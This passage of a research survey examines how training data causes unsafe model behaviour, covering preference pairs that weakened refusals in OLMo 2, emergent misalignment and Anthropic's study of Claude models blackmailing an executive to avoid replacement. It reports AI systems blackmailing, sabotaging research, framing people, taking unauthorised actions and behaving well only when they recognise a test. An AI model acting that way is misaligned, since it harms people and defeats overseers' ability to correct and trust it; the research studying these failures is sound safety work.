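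About 40% of the responses that the attribution methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But in two of three training runs, a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better.

In this type of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training compares their rewards. If all the responses receive the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. A bonus for some of them creates a difference, so steps with bonuses tend to have larger gradients. The methods had therefore found the steps in which the model was learning something, rather than the responses that taught the behaviour. Within the period when training was active, every method performed close to chance.

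Scoring each response separately did not solve the problem. By the checkpoint that Nautiyal analysed, the model used the nonsense word in 82% to 93% of its responses, so a response without it was improbable. Ranking responses by their probability under the model therefore identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After correcting for this, the gradient's direction ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where guessing would give 50%. Taking a fresh sample of responses from the second model lowered its figure from 62% to 53%. A study with only one run and one sample could therefore have concluded either that the gradient's direction helps to identify the behaviour or that it does not.

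The experiment covers one small model, one algorithm and an artificial behaviour confined to a single word. The analysis used newly generated responses because the training logs did not keep the original text. Larger models or other algorithms may behave differently, but Nautiyal's controls need few resources and would suit any such study: comparing the method with gradient size alone and with the probability of the text, and repeating it across several runs and samples.

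Nautiyal found one signal in all three runs. The gradient of the nonsense word alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of that word in the model's real responses, with cosine similarities between 0.11 and 0.30. Coalson and colleagues also got much better results from tokens than from whole documents, which suggests that attribution should focus on the words that carry a behaviour. It is unclear how this would work for a trait such as sycophancy, which no single word expresses. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data.

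## Unsafe behaviour traced to post-training data

In a Goodfire study, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated a loss of safety that nobody had planted in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model refused a class of harmful requests after SFT but answered them after DPO. The researchers had the checkpoints from just before and just after DPO, along with all 378,000 preference pairs used in that stage, and they reran DPO on edited data to explain the change.

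These prompts combine a harmful request with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. When the researchers asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both checkpoints refused in all 100 samples. When they added a limit of 50 words, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time. Harmful answers also rose sharply from the SFT to the DPO checkpoint across 120 such prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the rise was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter model. This measurement could exaggerate the effect because the researchers first noticed the pattern in that same collection, but they also found a jump on a separate set of more natural prompts.

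### Ranking preference pairs with a probe

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri first collected clear examples of the change. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled answers from both checkpoints with and without added formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests that produced harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the formatting instructions.

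They then ran both checkpoints' answers to each request through the SFT checkpoint and averaged its activations over each answer. If a(x, y) is that average for answer y to request x, the probe is the vector

v = mean of [ a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT) ]

over the 150 requests. Unlike the probes that researchers train as classifiers, this one is simply a direction, pointing from refusal towards compliance. For a preference pair with accepted response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the matching quantity is

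d = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻).

The pair's score is the cosine similarity d · v / (‖d‖ ‖v‖), which ranges from −1 to 1. If v were (3, 4) and d were (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the pair's labels reverses d and changes the score to −0.96.

Adding the vector v to the SFT checkpoint's activations made it comply with many more harmful requests when a formatting instruction was present, but hardly any more without one. The vector therefore affects the behaviour being studied rather than compliance with harmful requests in general.

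The five highest-ranked pairs, with scores just under 0.6, involved crude or sexual comic writing and mockery of public figures. In each, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, this was reversed. One accepted response, for example, refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore trained the model both to comply with and to refuse similar requests.

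The Allen Institute sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models and used GPT-4o to score them against a rubric. The best-scoring answer became the accepted one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. A harmful answer that followed detailed instructions well may have outscored a refusal without any human annotator making a mistake.

### Retraining on edited pairs

The researchers edited the dataset in several ways and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time. The reductions below are relative to a model retrained on the unmodified pairs.

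| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs is the cleanest test of cause, because swapping labels also adds new training in refusal, which could make the model safer even if the original pairs had done no harm. The 84% figure is hard to compare with the others because it probably required removing far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would involve at least one of the four dropped models, whereas 30,000 pairs are only 8% of the dataset. The 84% figure is also the best result from four methods of choosing which models to drop, each of which picked a different set. That method used a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150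 examples individually instead of with their average.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a gradient method that approximates influence and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. Both alternatives did better than the probe with 3,000 pairs removed, the smallest number tested, but the probe did best with 30,000 removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

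The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. Sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, from two checkpoints produces 3.2 million answers to score. Scoring them at the judge's cost per response would cost roughly $2,000. The gradient method used the same 150 examples as the probe, but the judge method required none. The probe is therefore cheapest for a developer who already has examples of the behaviour or wants to search several datasets for it.

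Swapping labels slightly lowered mathematics scores, and both swapping and removal made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

All the retrained models started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same training procedure, so the preference pairs must have caused much of the harmful behaviour. The pairs made the model more likely to give harmful answers, but the SFT checkpoint could already write them when the researchers altered its activations, without further training. The experiment doesn't show whether it learned to do so in pre-training or in SFT. Similarly, in the invented bank email example, the model already had the knowledge it needed, and the preference data taught it an exception to refusal.

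### The same fault in other preference data

OLMo 2 is one of several cases. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly using Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. In all four, DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests. It also reduced refusals of harmless ones, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an account of the same research, describes pairs in which the request presents something harmful as fiction, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses.

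Bhalla and colleagues could predict much of what DPO would change before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They measured which groups of features were more common in accepted responses than in rejected ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, these differences predicted 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed after DPO. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%.

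They also tested reward shaping, which changes the reward instead of the data. Training uses r − λs in place of the reward r, where s measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. A large enough λ can train the model to avoid the concept, whereas filtering can only remove data that teaches it. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

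A behaviour that grows during DPO may not originate there. For example, Dolci's preference pairs rewarded a peculiar kind of crude fan fiction, but DPO still tended to amplify the behaviour after the team filtered out the matching pairs. The team then found a substantially larger cluster of such stories in the data for the earlier SFT stage, so DPO had apparently strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned during SFT.

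Even datasets built for safety can mark unsafe responses as preferred. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular ones and found that the preferred response was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.6% of pairs from HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label marks the safer of two responses, and often both are harmful. Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one left 11.8% of the combined data.

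### When removing examples does not help

Removing suspect examples works for some behaviours, but not for most of the seven that Rosser and Lee examined in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after mid-training and trained it on about 25,000 SFT examples. They then looked for the sources of behaviours such as bold formatting, politically liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods ranked highest generally worked no better than removing the same number at random.

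Training only on coding problems produced most of the other behaviours but did not increase refusals. Adding back the examples that the attribution methods had linked to refusal made the model refuse again. Rosser and Lee suggest that mid-training had already given the model an assistant-like character with most of these traits, which almost any SFT data could bring out, but that the model learned refusal during SFT. The experiment used a shortened version of SFT that trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might give different results.

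The methods did work when the researchers knew which data was responsible. When a model was trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judging model ranked highest reduced this to zero, compared with 12.2% when a gradient method chose the examples and 13.9% when they were chosen at random. However, risky financial advice is easy for a judging model to recognise.

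### Gradients that reveal harmless-looking examples

Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, although such code is harder to recognise as a source of general misbehaviour. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal the connection. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then measured how closely the gradients of those answers matched the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones.

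The method separated insecure examples from secure ones with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is not far above guessing. It also needed a model that had already become misaligned, so this test shows how to investigate a failure rather than predict one. The team did not retrain these models without the high-scoring examples, so a high score does not prove that an example caused the misalignment.

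Emergent misalignment also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, usually late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The fine-tuning data may activate something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing a few directions that existed before fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening the same directions in the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases.

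Reddy and colleagues ran a retraining test on a more typical dataset, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 SFT examples. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of known unsafe answers, removed the top 20%, and trained four models on the rest. The table gives attack success rates for prompts optimised to break refusals, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge | 20% removed by gradients |
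|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering worked best for every model, although its lead over the judge was small for the largest one. All the gradients came from a single 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the ranking was useful across model families.

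It is unclear what made the removed examples unsafe. Mathematics solutions with Python error messages were 1.7 times as likely to be removed as the average example in their subset, and simple requests to write a Python function were also overrepresented. Reddy and colleagues propose that very direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they call these patterns only suggestive. Gradient filtering also removed about 40% of the examples in two safety-related subsets, including some plain refusals, so the score partly reflects a shared subject. The judge removed similar proportions of those subsets with much less benefit, so the amount of safety data removed cannot explain the difference.

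### Harmless answers to requests that sound harmful

*Safety Offset Learning* explains one way harmless data can weaken refusals. If a model tends to refuse a harmless request because of its alarming words, training the model on a helpful answer replaces a refusal with compliance, just as harmful fine-tuning does. The paper examines when this change spreads to requests that really are harmful.

They inserted alarming keywords into ordinary requests, left the harmless answers unchanged, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the modified examples. In the table, a model counts as answering a harmful request if its response contains no standard refusal phrase.

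| Keywords added | Training requests refused before fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, at random positions | 91% | 69% |

The same four keywords had very different effects depending on their position. When they always came at the end, the model could learn to ignore the end of the request and keep its general tendency to refuse. It could not do this when the keywords were scattered. A single scattered keyword had little effect because the model seldom refused those requests in the first place. Each condition was run only once, but the contrast between 5% and 69% is large.

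For the main dataset, an automated search rewrote whole requests so that the model was more likely to refuse, and the harmless answers were again kept. A content filter flagged none of the examples. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), three models trained on this data averaged 2.1 to 2.8 on one set of harmful requests. They averaged 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary instruction data and 4.6 to 4.7 after training on openly harmful data.

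When the researchers kept the source examples, answers and training budget fixed, training on the original requests left safety unchanged, while training on rewrites that provoked more refusals damaged it more. Elasticity, the idea that any further training lets a model drift back towards its pre-trained behaviour, cannot explain this difference. The model may still draw on knowledge it already had when it answers requests it used to refuse.

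A developer could look for such data by running the starting checkpoint on each training request and flagging the harmless ones it refuses. This would also flag the examples with keywords at the end, which did little harm. The researchers have no general way to measure in advance whether a model could learn a shortcut from a dataset. Data meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that sound alarming has the same basic form, so developers who use it should check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

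The original alignment data can also affect how much safety later training removes. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) aligned two versions of Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples each. One set of examples was similar to a general instruction dataset and the other was dissimilar, as measured by the model's internal representations. Both versions began with attack success rates of about 7%. After fine-tuning on the instruction dataset, the rates were 44.7% with similar alignment data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. When some safety examples were mixed into the fine-tuning data, the rates were 27.7% and 17.3%. The pattern did not hold for every kind of fine-tuning data, and it reversed slightly in one test with openly harmful examples.

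### Good behaviour in the wrong context

Training data can also cause harm even when both the requests and the answers are appropriate. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was right in one setting and tested them in another where the same advice would be wrong. For example, researchers should often keep their data so that others can reproduce their results, but reproducibility is not a good reason for an app to keep its users' sensitive data.

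The researchers generated 1,000 training examples for each of three subjects and removed the few that a judging model classified as misaligned. The table shows the range of misaligned answers across two Llama and two Qwen models, before and after fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
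| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The test questions closely resembled the training examples, so these rates do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The team also found 391 examples in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, where the user asks the model to choose between options such as vehicles. Training on these led to more unfair judgments about groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

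The models represented the training and test questions similarly, and fine-tuning shifted both representations in similar directions. Reducing this similarity during training substantially lowered misalignment in most settings, which is evidence that the similarity helps cause misalignment.

Filtering examples one at a time cannot solve this problem, because each example is good advice in its own context. The misalignment comes from how the model generalises to a context the dataset does not cover. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment on the privacy questions, but adding 50 examples of good answers about users' privacy brought it back to its original level. To choose those 50, a developer must already know which context is at risk, and general tests may not reveal it. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave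 misaligned answers more than 2% of the time.

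## Anthropic's investigation of blackmail by Claude

Xiao and Aranguri could rerun the training stage they suspected because DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model takes little compute. Pre-training a frontier model again to test one explanation would take far too much. Anthropic had this problem when it tried to work out why its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in a test. Its researchers changed the parts of training that were practical to repeat and inferred the cause from the results.

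### The test

*Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested models that act on their own. In one scenario, the model oversees the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge, and has a goal, which in some versions is to serve American interests. The emails show that an executive called Kyle will soon replace the model with a system that does not share its goal, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. The rate was 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

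Models from five developers therefore behaved alike. They probably learned from much of the same web text, so the resemblance is consistent with an origin in pre-training. But their developers also use similar post-training methods, and all the models faced the same heavily staged scenario, either of which could also explain the resemblance. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The 96% rate comes from one contrived scenario, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic has not seen the behaviour in real use.

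### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have generalised badly. Or safety training might not have covered some situations, and in those the model fell back on its pre-training prior, the expectations it learned in pre-training about how a text continues. The model would then treat the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI and continue it as such stories usually go. The team concluded that the third explanation was largely correct.

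Almost all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, it had tools and acted without a user guiding it. The theory of KL-penalised training predicts that a model will stay close to its earlier behaviour where the alignment data provides little signal, and the blackmail test looks like such a case.

The researchers tested whether safety training works better with more varied environments. They took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some supervised training, and then ran reinforcement learning on harmful requests in simple chats. In other runs, they mixed in versions of the same chats with tool descriptions and with longer, more varied system prompts (the instructions that a developer places before a conversation). The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were not useful for the requests. Even so, the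 model trained on the mixture improved slightly faster on honeypot tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

In another honeypot test, where the model can sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that a different name makes the model act less like that character. Misbehaviour was still common under the name Claude, though. The result is also weak evidence about where the underlying tendency came from. Even if faulty reinforcement learning had taught the model to sabotage research, training it to act as a safe character could restrain that tendency, and a new name would weaken the restraint.

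### How well the evidence excludes the other two

In a shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues say they ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail. But a run focused on alignment data cannot show whether training on coding or mathematics contributed. The direct test would be to train the model with and without the suspected tasks. The team describes such comparisons as part of its standard process but reports none for capability training in this case.

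Its baseline models provide better evidence. A base model that had received only a small amount of generic chat training, and no reinforcement learning of its own, had a blackmail rate of over 60%, so the behaviour does not require extensive reinforcement learning. However, the chat examples came from a production reinforcement learning run, so they may have carried over habits from another model's post-training. Running the scenario on a base model with no chat training would settle this.

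The first explanation also overlaps with the third. In a later experiment, the team needed examples of good conduct in situations like the test. Selecting them with its preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, worked worse than having a language model judge them. Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model in use at the time was poorly calibrated for such situations. Safety training had a gap if the preference model merely failed to tell good conduct from bad, but rewarded the behaviour if the model sometimes scored bad conduct higher.

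### Changing the prior with synthetic documents

To change the prior itself, the team used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). This continues training a base model on documents that language models have written for the purpose, such as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories. As in pre-training, the model trains on whole documents instead of on replies to a user. A short round of chat training follows, which mainly teaches the conversational format.

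The first experiment used 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other tests. A model trained on them misbehaved significantly less than one given the same chat training without the stories.

For a larger corpus, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each subtype. A fresh instance of Claude then revised each draft against the constitution, and a final scoring step discarded documents inconsistent with it. Claude was instructed to use a range of tones and to include some documents critical of the constitution, so that the collection would resemble real web text.

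Training on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens.

A model could memorise such documents without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have independently improved recall and reduced blackmail. Even after this training, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, so its attachment to the Claude character was still incomplete.

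The team then tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. The first was trained only on generic chat and tool-use data. The other three were trained on constitutional documents and then on either the same generic data, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four went through reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness, and the versions that began better aligned remained better aligned than the others.

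We would expect this persistence from the KL-penalised optimum. If reinforcement learning divides the odds of blackmail by five, whatever the starting point, a model that starts at 65% ends at 27%, and one that starts at 19% ends at 4%. The second model still blackmails less often, but the same would be true if bad chat data had caused the first model's 65% rate. Persistence therefore shows that later training did not erase what the model had learned from the documents, but it does not explain why the rate was high without them.

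### Training on dilemmas and on advice

The team also tried to fill the gaps in safety training directly. They started with the finished Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Training on scenarios that closely matched the tests reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the opportunity to misbehave.

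Training on better responses to the same kind of scenario helped far more. To generate these responses, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, for example telling the model to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed the instruction before training. The new responses reasoned about the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

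In the most efficient dataset, users ask for advice about dilemmas they face themselves, and the AI faces none of its own. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to choose a threshold by itself and suggests allowing fast automatic responses only where they are easy to reverse, with people still approving the serious ones. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas faced by the AI.

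| Model and measure | Added training | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, average of three tests | Similar dilemmas, good choices (30 million tokens) | 22% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4, average of three tests | Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | 22% | about 3% |
| Sonnet 4, average of three tests | The same, with more data (about 85 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
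| Sonnet 4, average of three tests | Advice to users (3 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
| Base model with light chat training, blackmail only | Constitutional documents and stories | 65% | 19% |

The last row uses a different starting model and a different measure, so it does not show that documents work less well than advice.

The weak result in the first row fits poorly with a simple version of the gap explanation. If the model had only lacked examples of this kind of situation, 10,000 closely matching ones should have made a large difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of an action are often insufficient and that the model has to learn why the action is right. Their advice data supports this. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the rate was 19%.

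Another possible reason is that the first set of responses came from the model itself, which already behaved well most of the time. Training a model on something it would already say changes little, as Kowal and colleagues reasoned about their projection difference. The added instructions and the rewriting both moved the responses further from what the model would have written on its own.

### Whether a successful remedy identifies the cause

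Both the advice conversations, which belong to post-training, and the documents, which imitate pre-training text, reduced misbehaviour. A remedy that works may therefore not show where a fault came from. If it always did, these results would mean the fault came from both stages.

In a sense, the third explanation places the source of the blackmail in both pre-training and safety training, since it combines an undesirable prior with safety training that failed to override it. The experiments support both parts, since improving the safety data helped, and so did improving the prior while keeping the chat training fixed. But these results show what can change the behaviour, not what produced it. Finding the cause would require removing pre-training text and retraining, whereas Kutasov and colleagues added new documents to a model already trained on the original corpus. They also did not trace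 the blackmail to particular documents.

Anthropic's public statement was more specific than this evidence supports. As Euronews reported in 2026, the company said it believed the blackmail stemmed originally from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself. The research post is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

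The critical essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects to this step. Hyperstition here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence. The essay accepts that characters in the training text influence models, but argues that the blackmail could have come from stories without any AI in them, such as one about an employee who is angry at losing a job. The scenario also includes an affair and a deadline, details that usually turn out to matter in fiction. In the discussion below the essay, the author suggests that reinforcement learning may instead have given the model a weak drive for power. In either case, many positive stories could have overwhelmed the original tendency.

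The rate of over 60% in a model without reinforcement learning counts against the power-seeking account, though there is doubt about where that model's chat examples came from. Nothing in the experiments counts against the account about human stories. A commenter defended the research by arguing that the best remedy and the original cause can lie in different stages of training, and that the positive stories at least show the prior still matters after ordinary post-training. This is a fair defence of the claim that pre-training contributed, but it does not help to decide which texts were responsible.

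In the first story experiment, the comparison model was not trained on any extra documents, so the improvement might reflect any text about considerate behaviour. Training other copies on control stories of the same length, about either scrupulous human employees or AIs facing no moral choice, would show whether the improvement depends on portraying well-behaved AIs. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know what the stories need to contain. They wrote many of them to portray good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

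Even that would test only the remedy. To test the cause, researchers would have to remove stories about hostile AIs from the training data and repeat pre-training. Tice and colleagues did something similar with small models in *Alignment Pretraining*, and misaligned choices became less common but did not disappear.

Some critics focused more on responsibility. Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming "the internet at large", and the essay on hyperstition argues that a company is responsible for what it builds from other people's writing. Anthropic's own explanation is that the behaviour also required a gap in its safety training, so even if the company is right, the text cannot be the whole cause.

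### How far the improvement extends

According to the shorter account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training, so the rate overstated how much its behaviour had improved in general.

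A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' internals, attributes Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests to this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Opus 4.6's internal states into text and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so in its output. The experiments on Sonnet 4 have the advantage that its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model cannot have read about it, whereas later models may have.

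A model that scores well on one scenario can still behave badly in others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that later Claude models still took unauthorised actions in other simulations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures, and that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They do not fully understand why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating.

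Related work suggests that the approach is useful beyond these experiments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour with a similar method, but the two teams overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both failures in this case fit that description, since safety training on chats did not prepare Claude 4 to act well with tools, and training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not prepare Sonnet 4.5 for less familiar ones.

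## What attribution implies for interventions while the model generates

Developers can test some explanations of unsafe behaviour without retraining, by changing how a model chooses its answers. If a model gives unsafe answers because it still behaves like its starting checkpoint, choosing the answers that least resemble that checkpoint's should make it safer. Pathmanathan and Huang built a method on this prediction, and harmful answers became less common. But a method can reduce harm for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it, so without good controls the result is only weak evidence for that explanation.

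### Deliberative alignment

The models in this study were trained with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the approach, and the company used it for its o-series reasoning models.

In Pathmanathan and Huang's version, a teacher model that already reasons well receives a request, such as one for a fraudulent bank email, together with the safety policy for that type of request. It writes out its reasoning, citing the policy, and then answers. A classifier discards unsafe examples. The researchers then remove the policy and use SFT to train a second model, the student, to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. The student therefore has to learn the rules from how the teacher applied them. Reinforcement learning can follow, with the classifier's verdict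 as the reward.

The study paired each of seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) with each of six students (0.5 to 14 billion). All 42 pairs went through supervised fine-tuning, and 12 also went through reinforcement learning. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers did damage students' general ability. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the largest student solved 44.2% of the problems after learning from the smallest teacher and 87.1% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

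The trained students often gave safe answers on other samples of a prompt they had failed. In one example, a user asks for little-known comedians whose jokes could be reused without detection. In one sample, the student considers only the policy on crime, decides that it does not apply, and lists some comedians. In another, it considers intellectual property and refuses. Intellectual property made up 3.4% of the training data, so the student may have learned that rule poorly. This is only one case, but it shows that a harmful answer can come from misapplying a new rule as well as from an old habit.

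Selecting among samples can help only if a model is inconsistent in this way. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are harmful. If every prompt has a 25% chance of a harmful answer, a perfect selector with eight samples would almost always find a safe one. If a quarter of the prompts always produce harmful answers and the rest never do, no selector can help. These students were between the two extremes.

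### Choosing the answer least like the starting checkpoint

Pathmanathan and Huang score a response by running it, with its prompt, through both the student and the student's starting checkpoint. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' internal vectors at the last token, taken from the same layer, and it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The method samples eight responses and keeps the one with the lowest score. This is a form of Best-of-N that needs no separate model to judge safety.

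For example, suppose that the vectors have two numbers and that three of the samples are as follows.

| Response | Student | Starting checkpoint | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the fraudulent email | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.99 |
| Explains how to report such emails | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| Refuses | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 0.60 |

The rule keeps the refusal, but it doesn't check whether a response is harmful, so it works only if harmful responses tend to have higher scores. It also applies to every prompt. For a mathematics question, it still picks the response least like the starting checkpoint, even though much of the student's mathematical skill came from that checkpoint.

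The main results use layer 12 in every model. The table shows average relative changes compared with taking a single sample. DAN and WildJailbreak, like StrongREJECT, are sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised.

| Training and selection rule | Fall in harmful answers: DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Loss of accuracy: GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, random choice | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
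| SFT, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| SFT, KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, layer 12 | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% |

The 28.2% reduction on DAN corresponds to a fall in the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 19.6%. The effect varied widely between students. Averaged over the seven teachers, the relative reduction on DAN was 57% for the largest Qwen model and 8% for Gemma. Using layer 12 in every model may explain some of this variation, since that layer is a quarter of the way through the largest Qwen model but three-quarters of the way through the Llama one.

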